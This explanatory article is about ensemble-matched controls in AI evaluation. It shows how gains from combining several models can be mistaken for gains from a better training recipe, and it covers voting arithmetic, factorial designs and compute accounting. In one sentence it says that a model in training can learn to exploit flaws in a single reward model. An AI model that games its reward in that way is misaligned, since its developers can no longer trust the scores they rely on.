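# Ensemble-matched controls when evaluating AI training methods

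## The problem: better training or more models?

Many methods for training AI models produce several models, then combine their answers or their weights. Combining models usually raises scores however they were trained, because their mistakes partly cancel. To test whether a new training method itself helps, researchers therefore need an ensemble-matched control, a baseline that combines the same number of ordinarily trained models in the same way. The exact phrase is rare, and most papers that use such a control call it something else.

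In a hypothetical case, a lab has one general model that answers 70% of a test correctly. The lab trains five specialists, in law, medicine, code, mathematics and everyday conversation, puts every question to all five and takes the most common answer. The score is 78%. The lab announces that specialist training raises the score by eight points and plans to use it for all its training.

This does not follow, because the lab changed two things at once: how it trains, and how many models answer. It never ran its old training five times over and let those five models vote. Suppose that plain vote scores 77%. Seven of the eight points are then the combining effect, the gain from using several models instead of one when the training stays the same. The remaining point is the method effect, the gain from the new training when the number of models and the way of combining them are the same on both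 sides:

78 − 70 = (78 − 77) + (77 − 70) = method effect + combining effect

If the plain vote had scored 72%, the lab would have been mostly right, but if it had scored 80%, specialist training would have lowered the score by two points while seeming to raise it by eight. In *PACE*, a framework for auditing systems of several cooperating language models, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) splits their gains in much the same way and calls the split "an accounting identity, not causal identification". The two parts add up to the total gain whatever baseline separates them, so they are only as informative as that baseline.

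Combining answers can raise accuracy by more than eight points. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that a language model with half a billion parameters went from 42.6% to 61.2% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, when the majority answer among many was scored instead of a single answer, with no change in training. The missing baseline also affects published comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read the tables of nine studies of multi-agent systems, five of which report both a single answer from one model and a combination of several answers produced without discussion. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared against the combined answers. Only about 15 of those 53 leads over the single answer were distinguishable from noise, and most of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so 53 in 123 is not an estimate for the literature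 as a whole.

The invented lab could still be right about specialists. In *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification*, Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2021) proved that the individual accuracies of independent classifiers set bounds on their combined accuracy but do not determine it, even when the classifiers are combined in the best possible way. They recommend building specialists rather than generalists. The theorem does not settle the lab's case, because five models from one lab are hardly independent. But it does mean that the lab has to run the control, because testing its specialists separately cannot give the answer.

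### Recipes, seeds and members

A recipe is everything that specifies how a model is trained: the data, the objective, the order of the training stages and the settings. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, so two seeds of one recipe give two different models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets the starting values of some trainable weights and the order of the examples, while the corpus, the settings and the number of steps stay the same. The researchers had been comparing recipes as though rerunning a recipe would give the same score. When they varied the seed, scores moved about twice as much as the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected on a 1,000-question benchmark.

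*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) describes a situation close to the invented one. Khan and colleagues trained Laya, a model that answers multiple-choice questions, with four seeds of a plain recipe and with five specialist recipes, each of which adds one kind of training example or switches one setting. Two models trained with the plain recipe on different seeds disagree on 9.5% of all test decisions. Three of the specialist recipes had only one seed each, and Khan and colleagues concede that for those three they cannot directly separate the effect of the recipe from seed noise. The invented lab has the same problem with all five of its specialists and with its old model.

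Papers also use "seed" for the random choices a finished model makes while it answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) put nine models through 20 evaluation runs each on small mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across these evaluation seeds. A new evaluation seed changes only the model's answers, so getting a new model requires a new training seed.

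An ensemble is a group of models, called members, that make one joint prediction. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, use the simplest kind, whose members differ only in their random seed. The combining rule turns the members' outputs into one. It can be an average of their probabilities, a majority vote, a minimum, or the judgement of another model.

There are three ways to get from several models to one result.

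- Combining outputs keeps every member running. If three models put the probability that an email is spam at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the averaged prediction is 0.6.
- Weight averaging works on the parameters themselves. A parameter that stands at 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another becomes 0.3, and so on through the whole network, until one model of the original size remains.
- Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of one or more others. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight into a single model of 300 million parameters, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that size.

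Strictly, only combining the outputs of several models makes an ensemble. The other two routes produce a single model, but it can keep much of the effect of combining models, and a fair comparison has to account for that.

### Where several models enter unnoticed

The invented lab knew it was using five models. Readers of published work can miss the extra models, because papers often mention them only in a few lines about training or testing, while the main results table shows one name and one score.

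- The released base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, that is, saved states of a single training run.
- *Limite 1B* (2026) releases the average of three runs with different data orders and learning rates, and the headline result of *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a search-ranking system, comes from an average of four runs of one recipe.
- One student model learns from more than ten specialist teachers in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and from twelve in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).
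- Some developers replace the single reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, with several, as *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes, since a lone scorer has flaws that the model in training can learn to exploit.
- TRM, a reasoning model, typically reaches its reported accuracy on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 by a majority vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, according to *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026).
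- Ten seeds of one method scored anywhere from 54% to 73% in *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), so a paper that reports its best seed sets the winner of ten draws against somebody else's single draw.

The effect of these extra models varies widely. In *Project Greenhouse*, the averaged model beat the average single run by 0.001 on one group of tests and 0.003 on the other, differences the paper describes as close to run-to-run noise. In *Limite 1B*, the averaged model beat each of the three runs on a mathematics test. A reader told only that the checkpoints were averaged cannot tell which result to expect.

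### Three controls and their names

An ensemble-matched control uses the ordinary training recipe, with the same number of models and the same combining rule as the new method. For the invented lab, the control is five models trained with the old recipe, each from a different seed, and combined by majority vote.

A compute-matched control gets the same amount of computation as the system it is compared with, but the term is unclear unless the writer specifies whether that means computation in training, in use, or both. If training computation is matched, the lab's control would be one general model trained with as much computation as all five specialists combined. If computation in use is matched, the control could be the old model answering each question five times, with a vote over its answers (usually called self-consistency).

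A parameter-matched control is one larger model with as many parameters as all the ensemble's members combined. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares a system of two cooperating models, each with 124 million parameters, to a single model with about 254 million. The single model reached lower perplexity (a language model's average uncertainty about the next token), which counts against the two-model design, at least for the one small model family tested.

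A compute-matched control may or may not also be parameter-matched. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) covers both cases, taking training compute as parameters times data. For an ensemble of five, the single model can have five times the parameters of a member and the same data, which matches the ensemble's total parameters and training compute. Or it can have about 2.2 times the parameters and 2.2 times the data. This uses the same training compute, but the model is less than half as large as in the first option and takes correspondingly less compute to run.

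The literature uses inconsistent names for these controls. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) uses both "random ensemble" and "compute-matched". It trains eight language models on eight separate domains of text, and its random ensemble has eight members trained on random shares of the pooled text. The random ensemble supports the paper's claim that the gain is "not merely due to ensembling more parameters". It is, strictly, a random-split ensemble, because after a shared first phase each member trains on only its own share of the data, whereas every member of a plain ensemble trains on all of it.

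When the "models" are several calls to a language model, authors tend to name the control after the budget. Some call it "budget-matched", *EMS* (2026) refers to a "similar agent-calls budget", and *PULSE* (2026) has a "matched-call" analysis. Others apply the control without naming it. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) averages four checkpoints from each of three training branches, so it lets its single-branch baseline average twelve checkpoints.

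A new method can pass such a test comfortably. *PULSE* compares an agent that investigates sensor data from cancer survivors with a simpler, fixed procedure. The agent led on the accuracy measure by 0.131 when the fixed procedure answered once, and by 0.126 when the procedure voted over seven answers, slightly more than the agent's average of 6.2 calls. The comparison matched only the number of calls, while tokens, response time and the information the agent could reach through its tools remained unequal.

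The choice of control can also change the conclusion about the same system. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) tested a language model that read candidate answers from two different models and wrote the final answer, using 100 questions that require facts from several documents. The system scored 9.3 points higher than when the model saw one candidate twice, 1.0 point higher than when it saw one candidate once, and 3.0 points lower than when it saw no candidates. The last two differences were too small to distinguish from zero. An author who reports only the 9.3-point gain, without naming the control, misleads the reader even though the number is correct.

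### What depends on the answer

The most direct consequence is for the choice of recipe. Specialist training requires the invented lab to sort its data by domain and maintain five training sets. If five seeds of the old recipe together score 77%, that work adds one point, and the lab could have gained the other seven with the recipe it already had. If they score 72%, the work is probably worthwhile.

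An ensemble also takes more compute to run. Kim and colleagues count the compute needed to generate text with an ensemble as the sum of what its members need, so the lab's 78% takes about five times as much compute per question as before. This can happen even when training budgets are equal. The largest eight-member system of Li and colleagues had the same number of training updates as a single model of 1.3 billion parameters, but its members have 10.4 billion parameters in total. They found that a few relevant members can often perform as well as all eight, which reduces the compute needed, though not to that of one model. A lab that can run only one model should compare single models, regardless of how a vote of five scores.

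The problem is more serious for safety claims. Suppose the five specialists, by majority vote, refuse nearly all dangerous requests, and the lab then releases only one of them to save money. The released model may refuse fewer, and nobody has measured its refusal rate on its own. Even when all the models stay in use, a gain from combining them may not carry over to other tests. *Baszta* (2026), which concerns a classifier of unsafe Polish text, averaged the probabilities of two of its models and raised one accuracy measure (micro-F1) from 0.929 to 0.933. On independent benchmarks, the pair did no better than the stronger model alone.

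## How much combining gains by itself

The invented lab's old recipe gained seven points from a plain vote of five models, with no change in training. Another lab might gain two points or none, depending on how accurate its models are on average and how much their mistakes differ. For some scoring methods, these two quantities determine the gain exactly.

### Averaging numbers and probabilities

Suppose several models estimate a number, and the ensemble's answer is the mean of their estimates. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity for its squared error. Write y for the true value, fₖ for the estimate of member k, and f̄ for the mean of the estimates. Each member's error has two parts:

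fₖ − y = (fₖ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (fₖ − f̄)², (f̄ − y)² and a cross term, 2(fₖ − f̄)(f̄ − y). The cross term vanishes in the average over all members, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fₖ − y)² − average of (fₖ − f̄)²

or, in words, ensemble error = average member error − spread of the members around their mean.

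If the true value is 10 and three members estimate 9, 12 and 15, their squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, which average 10. The mean estimate is 12, with a squared error of 4. The spread of the estimates around that mean is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, which equals the drop in squared error from 10 to 4.

The spread is never negative, so an ensemble of this kind never does worse than its average member. Beating the average member is therefore not evidence for a training method. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, where the estimate of 9 has a squared error of only 1.

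The identity also shows why combining five copies of one model gains nothing, since their spread is zero. "We want the networks to disagree!" Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, but increasing disagreement usually makes the individual networks less accurate. They trained five small networks on 200 examples of a simple function, withholding a different 40 from each to increase disagreement. The ensemble's error was the same as when every network saw all 200, so the extra spread only made up for the weaker members. In other set-ups, they got almost any result. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, proved similar exact decompositions for a wide range of scores and concluded that researchers should balance diversity against the other sources of error instead of maximising it.

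Researchers usually score language models by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose one member of an ensemble gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. Their losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. Averaging their predictions gives a probability of 0.6, which has a loss of 0.511. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so on this one answer it falls from 1.92 to 1.67 without any further training.

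The reason is that the loss, minus the logarithm, is a convex function, so its curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points. The loss of the averaged prediction is therefore never more than the average of the members' losses. This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds for any convex loss and any number of members. Here too, the better member alone has a lower loss (0.105) than the pair.

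*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) shows that, under a convex loss, adding a member to an ensemble never hurts on average. The proof uses Jensen's inequality again. The average of three members' predictions equals the average of the predictions of the three possible pairs, so the trio's loss is at most the average loss of the pairs. The same argument applies to ensembles of any size. The result requires that the order of the members carries no information, which is true of models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. Without this condition, the result can fail. For example, adding a copy of one member to a pair of independent members tends to make the ensemble worse, because the copied member then counts twice.

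A comparison of five new models with three old ones therefore favours the five before anyone has looked at the training.

### Shared errors set a floor

The gain from each further member shrinks, and correlation determines where it stops. Let s² be the variance of a member's error from question to question, and let r be the correlation between the errors of two members. The sum of K errors has a variance made of K terms s² and K(K − 1) terms rs². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

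s²(r + (1 − r)/K)

If the errors average zero, this is also the ensemble's mean squared error. As K grows, the (1 − r)s²/K term shrinks, but the rs² term stays the same because it comes from errors the members share. At r = 0.5, five members reduce the error to 60% of a single member's and ten reduce it to 55%, but no number of members can reduce it below 50%.

Averaging K members gives a fraction 1 − 1/K of the maximum possible gain, whatever r is. That is half with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. A control with five members therefore shows most of the combining effect, which helps when each member needs its own training run.

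By the same formula, K members with correlation r are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent members. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that, at r = 0.3, eight repeated attempts at competition mathematics are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones.

In practice the correlation can be much higher. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 rough-estimation questions to 15 language models and collected about 2.5 million answers. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906 across the questions. Averaging thirty answers from one model cut its error by a median of 1.7%, but would have cut it by 74 to 79% if the answers had shared no error on each question. Because these were repeated answers from finished models, the results measure the gain from self-consistency on this task. Combining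 models trained separately from different seeds could do better. Errors in answers from different models correlated at 0.591, which makes thirty such answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

Models from different companies also make highly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that the errors of any two correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of this correlation arises because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, rather than because the models share ignorance. But averaging can't remove these shared errors either, and at these correlations three models are equivalent to fewer than 1.3 independent ones.

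Models' errors may become more correlated as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or architecture, or if they are more accurate. The gain measured from combining older models is therefore a poor substitute for running the control on current ones.

### Majority votes

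A vote differs from an average of probabilities because it counts only which answer each member chose. Suppose three members answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such members, the figure rises to 83.7%, so the invented lab's 77% would suggest that its old models make many of the same mistakes.

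If each member is right only 40% of the time, the sum is 0.064 + 0.288, and the vote falls to 35.2%. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common among the members, right or wrong. (With more than two possible answers, members at 40% can still win the vote if their wrong answers scatter.)

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this arithmetic for juries in 1785 and, as Mattei and Garreau recount, noticed that even numbers break the pattern. If four independent members are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time when a coin toss settles ties, the same as for three members. If a tie counts as a mistake, the figure falls to 65.2%, so a paper that compares votes of four should state its tie rule.

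Real tests mix easy questions with hard ones. Suppose each member is always right on half the questions and right 40% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is again 70%, but a majority vote of three scores (100 + 35.2)/2 = 67.6%. Combining can therefore raise one recipe's score by 8.4 points and lower another's by 2.4, even when their single models score the same.

Mattei and Garreau proved a general version of this for classification error, which is not convex. Under some technical conditions, adding members to a large enough ensemble keeps improving it on questions where the members' average prediction is right, and keeps making it worse where that average ranks the right answer last. They illustrated this with a small network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions, tested on 443 images. They created the ensemble members by switching off random parts of the network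 at each pass. As they added members, log loss fell steadily, but accuracy showed no clear trend overall. It rose on the images that a very large ensemble gets right and fell on the others.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The best single model is a demanding baseline, and a vote could lose to it but still beat the average model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A minority of correct votes can win only if the wrong votes are split among several options, and here they mostly were not.

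The voting rule also affects the score. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) use a statistical model to show that when members share errors, adding members cannot bring a majority vote's error rate below a certain minimum. They also fitted an extended model to 174,384 votes by 28 language models on tasks of approving or rejecting cases. Choosing how many approvals a case needs, instead of always requiring a majority, reduced the loss from mistakes by 15.73%. If a new method used a tuned threshold and its control used a simple majority, the gain from the threshold would look like better training.

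For squared error, the identity implies that the relative gain from combining members is their spread divided by their average error. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, found a similar ratio for majority votes: the rate at which two members disagree divided by the members' average error rate. The share of the average member's mistakes that the vote removes is at most this ratio and, on yes-or-no tasks, at least the ratio minus one.

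The upper limit implies that a vote cannot gain more percentage points than the percentage of questions on which two members disagree. Two plain seeds of Laya, the multiple-choice model, disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, so a vote among such seeds could gain at most 9.5 points and would probably gain much less.

Both limits depend on a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. Roughly, questions on which a narrow majority is right must be at least as common as questions on which a narrow majority is wrong. Without this condition, a majority vote can make up to twice as many mistakes as the average member. The condition held in the settings they tested, from decision trees to neural networks.

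They also found that neural networks that fit their training data perfectly gain less from voting. When they fine-tuned 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, on seven language tasks, disagreement was lower than the error rate on every task and the gains were small. This suggests that combining large models fine-tuned on small datasets helps only modestly, although BERT is much smaller than current models and was trained differently.

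### Ten seeds of one recipe

A small gain can still be large enough to mislead. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly. They ran each recipe with ten seeds on CIFAR-100, a test that sorts small pictures into 100 classes, and averaged the ten outputs. A single ResNet-28-10 network scored 81.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points between seeds, while the ensemble scored 84.69%. The weaker ResNet-34 scored 71.66% alone and 76.85% as an ensemble.

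The ten seeds of ResNet-28-10 have nearly the same accuracy, but their ensemble beats them by about twenty times the standard deviation across seeds. Without an ensemble-matched control, a new method with no effect would have seemed to add 3.2 points. Repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error, because the gain from combining models is as repeatable as a real improvement.

On CIFAR-10, an easier test with ten classes, combining raised the accuracy of the same ResNet-28-10 from 96.70% to 97.20%. That is only half a percentage point, but it removes 15% of the mistakes, close to the 17% removed on CIFAR-100. Gains from combining are hard to compare in percentage points when tests differ in difficulty.

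Networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that this is because many classes have several recognisable features, and each network learns only some of them. For example, a network can identify a car by its headlights, wheels or windows. The features it learns early depend on the seed, and they suffice for most training pictures. Once it has memorised the few pictures that are left, further training does little to teach it the missing features. Networks with other seeds learn different selections, so an ensemble covers more of the features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for a simple two-layer network on data built to have this structure, which is far from a proof for language models.

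A Microsoft Research article questions whether averaging merely cancels random noise, since 100 members typically do no better than ten. This is weak evidence, because by the correlation formula ten members already achieve 90% of the available gain. A test on artificial data provides stronger evidence. On inputs drawn from bell-shaped distributions, the accuracy of single networks varied more between seeds than on CIFAR-100, but averaging them brought no improvement. The gain from combining depends on the data as well as the training recipe, so a lab should measure it on the same test as the new method.

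Size alone does not explain the gain either. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum of ten ResNet-34 networks as one model, and it scored 68.88%, lower than a single network, though there are better ways to build a larger model.

### Recipes that make different mistakes

Models trained with different seeds differ only by chance. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 models whose training itself differed. They tested the models on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, and paired ResNet-50, a standard network, with increasingly different partners. The main comparison used only partners with 74 to 78% accuracy, so that no pair could do better just by containing a much better model. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one model got right, since these are the images on which a partner can help.

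| Partner of the ResNet-50 | Main difference | Partner alone | Exactly one right | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | seed | 76.20% | 8.50% | 77.31% |
| ViT-B/16 | architecture | 74.55% | 14.72% | 78.85% |
| SimCLR | training objective | 75.60% | 12.77% | 78.35% |
| CLIP-S | objective and data | 75.67% | 16.87% | 80.42% |
| ALIGN | objective and data | 75.50% | 22.95% | 83.42% |

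Pairs whose training differed more tended to share fewer errors and gain more from being combined, though ViT-B/16 and SimCLR are exceptions. CLIP-S and ALIGN, at the bottom of the table, were also trained on large collections of captioned images that were not in ResNet-50's training data, so the experiment does not show how much of their contribution comes from the method alone.

The pair of ResNet-50s is an ensemble-matched control for the pair with ALIGN. The first ResNet-50 scores 76.5% alone, so the split from the previous section reads

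83.42 − 76.5 = (83.42 − 77.31) + (77.31 − 76.5) = 6.11 + 0.81

The method effect is 6.1 points. Yet ALIGN by itself is a point less accurate than the network it joined. **A mixed-recipe ensemble can win although no recipe in it is better.**

An ensemble of different recipes can have lower error than an ensemble of seeds from one recipe, even if its members are individually no better. Suppose all members have the same error variance. If five seeds of one recipe have errors that correlate at 0.6, the ensemble's error variance is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of a single member's. If five different recipes have errors that correlate at 0.3, it is 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44, about a third lower than the same-recipe control.

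Even a clearly weaker partner can improve accuracy. Pairing the ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP-S that was 63% accurate raised accuracy to about 78%. But the most accurate model in the data from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues fell from 90.24% alone to 88.97% when paired with the ResNet-50, because the ResNet-50's mistakes outweighed its help.

Results for language models are less encouraging so far. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, error fell by 6.6% compared with teams drawn from each model separately. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of the best single model. Simpler ways of creating differences may not work at all. *Model Capability Dominates* tested the idea of giving each voter a different strategy for solving the problem and rejected it.

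If the invented lab's five specialists beat five seeds of the old recipe by one point, the lab may have learned only that specialists in law, medicine and code make different mistakes. That would be a good reason to run all five together, but not to release one alone.

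## Choosing what to hold equal

To find out whether a new recipe trains better models or only models that combine well, a lab needs four scores: one for a single model and one for an ensemble under the old recipe, and the same two under the new one. Suppose a second lab tests a new recipe using five-member ensembles and gets these results.

| | One model | Five models combined | Gain from combining |
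|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| New recipe | 61 | 68 | 7 |
| Gain from the new recipe | 1 | 2 | |

The lab might compare 68 with 60 and announce a gain of 8 points. That gain has three parts:

68 − 60 = 1 + 6 + 1 = method effect + combining effect + interaction

The new recipe improves a single model by 1 point (61 − 60). Combining models adds 6 points under the old recipe (66 − 60) and 7 under the new one (68 − 61), so the new recipe produces models that combine better. The extra point is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when the lab makes both changes.

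The two-part split used for the first invented lab had no interaction because it compared the recipes only as ensembles. Here it would give a method effect of 2 (68 − 66) and a combining effect of 6. Method effects of 2 and 1 are both correct, because changing the recipe gains 2 points for a lab that runs five models and 1 point for a lab that runs one.

Training the two ensembles is enough to get all four scores, because each member can also be scored as a single model. For the one-model column, the lab can average the five members' scores, which is steadier than using one run. This average can mislead when the members are specialists, so a lab that plans to release only its law specialist should enter that model's score instead.

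Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace it to agricultural research and give the definitions Frank Yates published in the 1930s. Yates averaged each effect over both settings of the other factor, which here gives a method effect of 1.5 and a combining effect of 6.5. He also halved the interaction, to 0.5, so that subtracting it from the method effect or adding it gives the separate effects: 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for a single model and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 for the ensemble. No lab in this example would gain the average of 1.5 points by changing its recipe, since each runs either one model or five. Because not every paper halves the interaction, the same result can be reported as 0.5 in one paper and 1 in another.

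Averaged effects are more useful for deciding which of two changes mattered more. Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara (2026) used them on a similar problem in chemistry in *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks*. Papers on predicting molecular properties often compare a new model with a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, but also change how the molecule is described. Talkhan and colleagues tested every combination of model and description. On solubility data from an outside source, a better description reduced the error by 0.337 and a newer model reduced it by 0.064. With the better description, the random forest beat the published solubility score of a recent neural network.

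They call one effect larger only if the difference between the two averages exceeds the interaction, because then it is larger whichever change comes first. The invented scores pass this test, since 6.5 − 1.5 = 5 is more than 1. Results also depend on the starting point. For another property, the description mattered more than the model when the comparison started from one common description, but not from another. Similarly, a combining effect measured with five members and a majority vote may not hold for ten members or for averaged probabilities.

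### When members combine better

An interaction between a recipe and ensembling counts in the recipe's favor only if the lab deploys the ensemble. If the lab releases one model, users get the 1-point gain but not the extra gain from combining models.

Medical researchers often plan factorial trials assuming that the treatments don't interact. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks that tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug together. By assuming that the two drugs worked independently, the researchers could use all the patients to estimate each drug's effect. This assumption is riskier for training recipes, because a new recipe can easily change how strongly the ensemble members' errors correlate. A lab that doesn't score an ensemble trained with the old recipe has only three of the four scores and cannot detect an interaction.

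Kim and colleagues first chose the number of passes through the data and the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters that limits overfitting) to make single language models as good as possible. Ensembles did better when each member made more passes with less weight decay. These settings lowered the projected loss for an unlimited number of members from 3.34 to 3.27. The researchers suggest that members that overfit more may learn different aspects of the data. A lab that tunes its recipe on single models can therefore reject the settings that would make the best ensemble.

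Interactions can also be negative. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small language model in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds for each. One change, a gate on the attention layers' output, reduced the loss by 0.019 when added to the plain model. Averaged over the tested combinations, it increased the loss by 0.002, which was too small to distinguish from zero. At least one of the other changes presumably reduced its benefit, though the experiment could not show which.

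A recipe's benefit can overlap with the benefit of combining models in the same way. Suppose the new recipe had scored 64 as a single model and 67 as an ensemble of five. It would add 4 points to a single model but only 1 to the ensemble, an interaction of −3. This might happen if the recipe removes much of the random error that combining would cancel anyway. The recipe would still be good for a lab that deploys one model, but a test only on ensembles would make it look nearly useless.

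### The controls and their questions

The two-by-two design shows what a recipe adds, but not whether several models are a good use of the compute. That takes other controls.

| Control | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| K seeds of the old recipe, same combining rule | Is the new recipe better when both sides use K models? | Whether K models are worth their cost, and whether one new model beats one old one |
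| Random-split ensemble | Does it help to divide the data by domain instead of at random? | Whether members that each train on all the data would do better |
| One larger model | Would one model with all the parameters do as well? | Whether a gain comes from the recipe or from combining |
| One model trained longer | Would one small model do as well with all the training compute? | Whether a gain comes from the recipe or from combining, and whether it justifies the higher running cost |
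| One model sampled K times | Are several answers from one model enough? | Whether K separately trained old models would do better |

If five new models beat one larger model trained with the old recipe, the lab knows that its whole system is a good use of the compute. But five old models might have beaten the larger model by even more, and the lab can only find out by also testing an ensemble of K seeds of the old recipe.

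Sampling one model K times needs no extra training, and the gains from voting reported in *Neural Thickets* show that this control can be hard to beat.

### Counting the computation

A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the usual approximations from this:

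training = 6 × parameters × training tokens

use = 2 × parameters, per token

Training a model with 1 billion parameters (1B) on 20 billion tokens (20B) takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training four such models takes 4.8 × 10²⁰. The table compares these four models with some possible controls.

| System | Operations in training | Operations in use, per token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
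| Four 1B models, 20B tokens each | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10⁹ |
| One 4B model, 20B tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10⁹ |
| One 1B model, 80B tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Four 1B models, 5B tokens each | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10⁹ |
| One 1B model, 20B tokens, sampled four times | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10⁹ |

A 1B-parameter model trained on 80B tokens takes as much compute to train as an ensemble of four 1B models trained on 20B tokens each, but only a quarter as much to run. If a 20B-token dataset is instead split randomly among the four models, each trains on 5B tokens, and the ensemble takes no more compute to train than one such model trained on the whole dataset. Training all four on the full dataset with different seeds would take four times as much.

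After processing 60 billion tokens, the ensemble has used as much compute in operation as it did in training. After a trillion tokens, its total is about 8.5 × 10²¹ operations, compared with 2.5 × 10²¹ for the 1B model trained longer. Researchers could truthfully call these two systems compute-matched, even though the ensemble uses more than three times as much compute over its lifetime.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) chooses model sizes by adding the compute used in training to the compute used in running the model. The paper calculates that a developer who wants the quality of a 13B model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can save 17% of the total compute by training a 7B model on more data. The developer has to estimate demand before training.

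*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that extra training reduces total compute once it saves more compute in use than it adds in training, provided quality is equal. The same reasoning applies to ensembles. Suppose a single 1B model could match the four-model ensemble after training on 200B tokens. Training it would take 7.2 × 10²⁰ more operations than training the ensemble, but each token in use would take 6 × 10⁹ fewer. The single model would require less compute overall after 120 billion tokens in use.

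Generating several answers from one model can also take less compute than generating one answer from each of several models. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) counts the prompt only once when calculating inference compute, however many answers the model generates. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and each answer has 200, one model processes 1,800 tokens to give four answers. Four models process 4,800, because each has to process the prompt. If all the models are the same size, a control needs four answers from one model to match the ensemble's number of votes, but 19 to match its compute.

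The same number of operations can take different amounts of time and money. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time a chip spends on each token as either the time to read the parameters from memory or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. Requests that the chip processes together share one reading of the parameters, so four answers from one model can share a reading, while four different models need four. When there are few requests, the four models can take up to four times as much chip time. With enough requests for each model, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading and the difference disappears.

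The approximations are less accurate for some comparisons. They omit the compute used to attend to earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. By the fuller formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the omitted compute equals the counted compute at about 25,000 tokens for a model 2,048 units wide. Narrower models reach this point at shorter lengths, so on long documents four small models take more compute to run than one model of their combined size. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that ignoring the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, biases estimates for small models. This matters for ensembles because every member has its own embeddings.

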